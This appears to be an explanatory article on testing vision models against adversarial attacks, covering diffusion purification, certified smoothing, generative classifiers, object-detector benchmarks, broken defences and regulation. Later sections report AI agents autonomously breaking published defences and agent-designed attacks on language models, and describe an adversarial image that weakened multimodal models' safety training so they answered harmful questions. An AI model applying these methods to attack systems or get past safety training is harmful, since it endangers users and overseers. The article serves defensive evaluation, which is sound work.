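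NADD's advantage over earlier purifiers is also uncertain. The team attacked only 512 images, so chance could shift its robust accuracies by about four points either way. Against ℓ2 perturbations, NADD's lower figure was 81.0 per cent and repeated purification's was 83.6.

The clearest improvement is in speed. The times below are for purifying one ImageNet picture on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Adversarial training adds no time at this stage.

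| ImageNet, budget of 4/255 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Added seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, from Nguyen and colleagues | 71.5 | 38.7 | 4.1 |
| Repeated purification, from Nguyen and colleagues | 70.7 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| NADD, from Nguyen and colleagues | 76.2 | 44.2 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training with a diffusion teacher, from Huang and colleagues | 76.3 | 56.4 | 0 |
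| RobustBench leader, from Bunzel | 78.8 | 62.1 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues call 44.2 per cent a record for both purification and adversarial training, but they compared NADD only with older adversarially trained models. The three purifiers protected an older and weaker type of classifier than the last two rows use, so a stronger one might raise their scores. However, their ImageNet scores may also be too high, because they come only from AutoAttack, which was the more lenient test on CIFAR-10.

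One second per picture is still too slow for the real-time uses the team suggests, such as driverless cars. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces a new picture about every 0.03 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD only against small perturbations and left attacks tailored to its correction step for future work. Content edits are probably harder for any purifier to counter, since IDATA was almost as successful against a diffusion-based cleaner, even without being adapted to it.

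### A guarantee within a radius

Certified smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. The program makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, if the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, no perturbation shorter than R can change the answer:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

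Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal value falls below a given number. R is an ℓ2 distance.

The proof works by finding the worst case. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph "dog", and an attacker wants to shift all the copies together so that fewer than half get that label. The classifier easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. On that classifier, a shift of length d lowers the "dog" share from p to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The attacker would need a shift at least as long against any other classifier with the same p.

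No adaptive attack within that radius can succeed unless the program has overestimated p. Guarding against overestimates makes the method slow because it requires many copies of the image. With σ at 0.25, even if every copy is classified as "dog", 100 copies support a radius of only 0.38 at 99.9 per cent confidence. A thousand copies support 0.62, and 100,000 support 0.95.

These radii are small compared with the budgets in the tables above. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. For a 224-pixel ImageNet picture and a budget of 4/255, it is 6.1. More noise would extend the radius, but the classifier would then recognise fewer of the noisy copies. The same calculation shows the limit of the argument for purification. Noise of 0.25 is much larger than the attacker's change to any single value, but the whole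 change, with a length of 1.74, is still seven times the noise along its direction.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a diffusion model can help by cleaning the noisy copies before an ordinary classifier labels them. This combines purification with a vote and a proof. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often slow or do worse than adversarially trained models under attack. However, a certificate guarantees a minimum, whereas a better attack may lower the robust accuracy measured with an earlier one.

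Like the two certified defences that Song and colleagues' GAN attack got around, smoothing offers no guarantee for images made from scratch.

### Which label best accounts for the image?

An ordinary classifier learns to go from an image to a label. A generative classifier learns what images of each category look like, and then asks which category makes the image in front of it most probable. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

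p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

If the categories are equally common, only p(x | y) matters. Suppose the natural logarithm of this probability is −2,000 for "dog" and −2,003 for "cat". The image is then about 20 times (e³) as probable under "dog" as under "cat". If these are the only two categories, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 95 per cent.

The method might resist attacks because it has to account for the whole picture. A faint pattern added to a picture of a dog may push an ordinary classifier's score towards "cat", but it does little to make the picture look like a typical cat. The program can also refuse to answer when even the winning score is unusually low. For example, if real dogs usually score around −1,500, a score of −2,000 is suspicious even though "dog" wins.

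Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) tested generative classifiers before diffusion models were common, in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. Their classifiers resisted small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations better than ordinary networks, and their detection methods caught many of the successful attacks. But the tests were easy, since one used handwritten digits, on which every model scored above 98 per cent without an attack, and the other involved only telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 pictures. On all ten CIFAR-10 categories, two of the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the unattacked pictures correctly. A hybrid that used features from an ordinary network did better, and it was more robust than that network alone.

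The attackers in these tests had the classifier's gradients but did not know about the detector, so the detection results do not come from an adaptive attack. The attacks also predate AutoAttack.

Diffusion models have since made the idea work on more realistic pictures. The program adds noise to the image, denoises it once for each possible label, and picks the label whose result is closest to the original:

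label = the y that minimises the average of ‖ x − x̂₀(xₜ, y) ‖²

Here x̂₀(xₜ, y) is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image when it assumes label y. According to Huang and colleagues, such classifiers have shown adversarial robustness, rely less on misleading cues such as backgrounds, and tend to make the same mistakes as people. This last property matters because an image that fools both people and the model is not adversarial. Researchers can also combine the method with smoothing to get a robustness certificate.

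The amount of computation grows with the number of labels. If each label needs 50 denoising calls, a CIFAR-10 picture needs 500 and an ImageNet picture 50,000. Huang and colleagues say this limits both practical use and full testing on ImageNet, so there is no ImageNet figure to compare with the RobustBench leader's 62.1 per cent.

Li and colleagues did not test unrestricted images, against which their detector would probably be less useful. It rejects pictures to which its generative model assigns a low probability, on the theory that adversarial images lie far from natural ones. An attacker who uses a good generator starts with pictures that are probable by design. Comparing labels might still give the right answer, since a well-drawn dog should fit "dog" better than "cat", but the attacker could also guide the generator towards pictures on which that comparison fails.

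## Why must a resilient vision model be tested again as attacks change?

Robust accuracy measures how well a model performs against the attacks used to test it. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell as researchers used better attacks, although the defence had not changed. A model may also encounter a kind of alteration that was in neither its training nor its tests.

### Attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how much training against one kind of attack protects a model from others. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. They then tested the networks against six other attacks, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow, each adjusted to do the most damage.

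Each score is the network's accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy that a network trained on that attack can reach.

| Largest change used in training, from Kang, Sun and colleagues | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Score, same kind of attack | Score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
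| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a budget of 4/255 tripled the score on the other attacks, so the protection extends to them somewhat. Beyond 8/255, the networks got better at resisting the attack they had trained on but worse at resisting the others. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would choose 16/255 and get a model that was less accurate and weaker against the other attacks.

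Training a model on several kinds of attack at once may not protect it against all of them, because the kinds can conflict. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained classifiers on both small pixel perturbations and colour changes, using CIFAR-100. Classifiers trained with a method called RAMP kept 25.5 per cent accuracy under a strong pixel attack but only 2.9 per cent under one of the colour attacks. Those trained with another method, MNG, kept only 4.7 per cent under the pixel attack but 30.3 per cent under the colour attack.

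The team uses gradients to explain why making a classifier ignore changes such as colour can make it more sensitive to pixel attacks. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, and a cat turns into a dog when both rise together. To tell the animals apart, the classifier needs a gradient g that responds enough to that change, say g · (1, 1) ≥ 2. The shortest such gradient is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. Suppose also that changing the first number alone alters only the animal's colour. A classifier that ignores colour must have a gradient of zero in that direction, so its shortest possible gradient is (0, 2), with a length of 2. A small perturbation can raise the loss by roughly the perturbation's length times the gradient's length, so ignoring colour makes this classifier about 41 per cent more sensitive to pixel attacks. The argument holds only for small changes, and only when the direction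 that turns a cat into a dog partly overlaps with the colour directions.

TaFD, the team's own method, predicts the type of attack from how fine its pattern is, then sends the image to a part of the network trained for that type. It scored 13.6 per cent on the pixel attack and 37.4 per cent on the colour attack. These scores are better balanced, but the colour attacks in the test had the same settings as those in training, and an attacker who knows the design can try to make TaFD misidentify the type of attack.

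No training set can include every future attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) makes this point about the usual approach of training on an assumed set of possible perturbations. Even a small difference can matter, as with Zimmerli and colleagues' network, which coped with new mask shapes but not new mask colours. Robustness evaluations often cover only one type of attack, according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which uses 21 attacks.

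### Counting several attacks together

Suppose a model reads 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 200 of them and attack B on 300, and 80 images appear in both groups. Tested separately, the attacks suggest a robust accuracy of 80 or 70 per cent. An attacker who can use either one succeeds on:

200 + 300 − 80 = 420 images

The robust accuracy against attacks A and B together is therefore 58 per cent. It would be 70 per cent if B had also succeeded on every image where A did, and 50 per cent if they had never succeeded on the same image. A developer cannot calculate this accuracy from the two success rates alone and has to record each attack's result for every image.

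A model's average accuracy over several attacks hides how poorly it does against the most effective one. TaFD had the best average in its comparison, 31.9 per cent over seven attacks on CIFAR-100. But its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the seven cannot exceed its lowest accuracy against any one of them, which was 13.6 per cent.

### A benchmark for object detectors

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, February 2026) compared four attacks under the same conditions. Two, EBAD and CAA, make a detector mislabel objects. PhantomSponges makes it report objects that are not there, and OSFD causes errors of every kind.

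The team further trained the detector YOLOv3 on different sets of attacked photographs. The table gives the detector's mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training photographs, from Winter and colleagues | No attack | EBAD | OSFD | CAA | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
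| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

The model trained on the mixture nearly matched the better of the two single-attack models in the EBAD and OSFD columns, and it beat both on CAA and PhantomSponges, which it had not been trained on. So training on a mix of attacks can work well when the attacks cause different errors, at least when they all make digital changes across the whole image.

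These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do against an attacker who adapts. Extra training on only unattacked photographs raised YOLOv3's score on a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this gain to training on photographs like those in the test. The score would also rise if the attacked test images had been made to fool the original YOLOv3 and worked less well against the retrained one. The paper does not mention making new attacked images for each retrained detector.

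The benchmark also tested transfer. OSFD images made with YOLOv3 lowered the scores of six detectors by 84 to 93 per cent, but they lowered the score of DINO, a modern transformer-based detector, by only 27.3 per cent. The other three attacks lowered DINO's score by less than 5 per cent. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformers.

The benchmark's own results suggest a narrower conclusion. DETR is transformer-based like DINO, but the same OSFD images lowered its score by 89.5 per cent. DINO's score fell by 40.2 per cent, more than the paper's text reports, when the surrogate was a detector built on a smaller network of the same transformer family. DINO's resistance may therefore come partly from a lack of similar surrogates. The benchmark did not include direct attacks on DINO, so it does not show how DINO would perform against an attacker with access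 to it.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* attacked each model directly, in 7,200 measurements covering five test conditions, and found that convolutional networks often did best. Its models were fairly small and had little training data for the task. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a type of architecture as a defence.

### Published defences that later failed

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It credits Athalye and colleagues (2018) with breaking eight and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) with breaking thirteen. Researchers choose which defences to attack, so these numbers do not give the share of all defences that fail, but they show that passing peer review is weak evidence of robustness.

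Many of the defences in the 2018 study made the gradient useless without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification. Values of 0.532 and 0.534 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the model looks robust. But an attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient and put it back when checking the result. Although this gradient is approximate, it is often good enough to find the errors.

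After 2018, more designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences tested this way and broke them. A designer who has spent months building a defence may not look very hard for the attack that defeats it, so a test by someone else is worth more.

### Can AI agents break defences without help?

Developers do not often repeat expert testing, partly because it is slow. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether AI agents could do this testing. They narrowed more than 600,000 preprints down to 46 papers whose defence code they could run, which gave 51 implementations, and added 24 defences rewritten as exercises for a course. For each defence, the agent receives a description and the code, and must produce images that the defended model misreads.

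The last two rows of the table come from the later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published at the ICML conference in 2025.

| Defences broken (%) | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Best agent on research code, first version | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Several agents combined | 37 | 87 |

Claude Opus 4 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many of the real defences. The main obstacle seems to have been research code, which is often messy and poorly documented. In the first version, agents did not do much better even when given a paper describing how to break the defence.

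An attack that succeeds in this benchmark does not always break the defence in its best form, since some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. But all these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become far better at working with large codebases, so agents today would probably score well above 37 per cent.

Agents can also invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agent-designed attacks on language models beat more than thirty existing ones, and argues that every defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. Whether the same holds for image classifiers still needs testing, but competent adaptive attacks are becoming easier for attackers and developers alike to produce.

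### Are large multimodal models safer?

Adversarial images made against one model can also mislead multimodal models, even though these learn from far more images than an ImageNet classifier and can describe what they see in words. The location edits misled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same kind of edit barely affected GPT-5's captions, so a good result on captions is weak evidence that a model is safe in another task.

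The measured success rate of attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture also depends on the question the model is asked. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses two tests. In one, the model answers a yes-or-no question, and "no" counts as a success for the attack. In the other, the model names the main object without being told the label, and a second language model judges whether the answer matches the label or a synonym.

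Suppose the picture shows a beagle. A model that tends to agree with its user may say yes to "Is this a beagle?" even if it would not have given that answer unprompted. Asked an open question, it may answer "a dog", and the judge has to decide whether that is an error. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same image. Both need a comparison with the unaltered pictures, since a model that calls every beagle a dog would give that answer without an attack.

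Longer reasoning could help a model notice that a supposed banana has a bun and a slice of cheese. It would help less if the attack had already distorted the features that the language part of the model receives, because the model would then reason from a false description. The location results do not show whether longer reasoning helps, since they do not compare short and long reasoning on the same pictures. That comparison would be simple to run, and it should include unaltered pictures to check whether longer reasoning makes the model doubt correct answers.

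A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a multimodal model can also fail in other ways. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment by Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, who altered a picture of a panda to make three older models produce derogatory text. The picture also weakened the models' safety training, making them more likely to answer harmful questions on other subjects, such as murder.

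### When to test again

A new model version is the clearest reason to retest. Winter and colleagues tried an older attack, TOG, on two implementations of the same model, YOLOv3. It cut one's score from 78.7 to 1.9, but the other's only from 75.8 to 59.5. A test result applies to the particular parameters and surrounding code tested, including any resizing. Another attack in the same study lowered DETR's score to 13.2, but resizing the attacked images to their original size raised it to 66.6.

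A vision model must also be tested again when a new class of generator appears. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that researchers are adapting diffusion-based attack methods from one field to another, so a method that now works only on classifiers may soon work on other systems. A better generator can also produce convincing pictures of situations that an older one drew badly, which gives attackers and testers a wider range of situations to use.

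A third reason to test a model again is that it is being put to a new use. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM that companies do a reasonable amount of safety testing before they release a chatbot, but these tests may not anticipate attacks on a product that someone else builds with it. Robey's team found robots and self-driving systems much more vulnerable than the language models inside them. A company that puts an existing model into a vehicle therefore has to test the vehicle's whole system.

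The routine can be fairly simple. The developer keeps a fixed sample of labelled photographs and a collection of adversarial images that fooled earlier versions. Running the saved images takes little compute and shows whether an old weakness has returned. It cannot show that a new version is robust, because those images were made for a different model, as the TOG result illustrates. The developer also needs to attack the new version directly, with its defences in place, and to try at least one kind of attack not used in training. People then check a sample of the apparently successful attacks, and the final score counts only the photographs on which every attack failed.

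Small differences between versions may be due to chance. With 1,000 photographs and a robust accuracy of 58 per cent, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Testing each version on the same photographs makes the comparison more precise, but a developer who tunes the model to them for long enough will need new ones.

Attacks can improve while a deployed model stays the same, so the model needs to be retested occasionally. How often depends on how much harm an error could do. A photo-sorting app can wait for its next update, but a system that controls access to a building probably should not.

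### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as many biometric systems and the safety components of regulated products. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be resilient to outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities, in slightly different words from the June 2023 draft amendment that Beerens and colleagues quote. It also requires measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning "where appropriate", and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not list the attacks that a developer must try, but a single test before release would be weak evidence that a system stays robust throughout its life.

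Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Developers can find the dates that now apply in the amended text.

NIST's voluntary taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen. A developer can use these categories to find gaps in a test plan, such as tests that all assume the attacker has no access to the model. NIST also advises testing defences against strong adaptive attacks.

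### Is the effort better spent elsewhere?

Some developers would do more good by fixing common errors and having people review doubtful cases than by defending against attacks. Confirmed attacks on vision systems are scarce, while ordinary mistakes happen every day. Suppose a model processes a million images a month and gets 2 per cent, or 20,000, wrong. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and half of those succeed, attacks add 500 errors. Correcting a tenth of the ordinary mistakes would prevent 2,000 errors, four times as many as stopping every attack. Stopping the attacks would do more good only if each successful one caused more than four times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

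Unlike hardening, human review doesn't depend on predicting the attack. A reviewer would immediately recognise a stop sign with stickers on it or an advertisement covered in noise. But people cannot review a million images a month, so a program has to choose which ones they see, usually those on which the model is least confident. An attacker can avoid this selection by making the model confident in a wrong answer. Random checks would still catch some of these images, though only after the model had acted on them.

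This argument is stronger against hardening a model than against testing it. In Kang, Sun and colleagues' experiment, the strongest training lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points, which would be too large a loss for most products. Testing leaves the model unchanged, and some of the same tests also find common errors that would matter even if nobody attacked it. For example, a detector that fails in the worst artificial fog may also have trouble in real fog.
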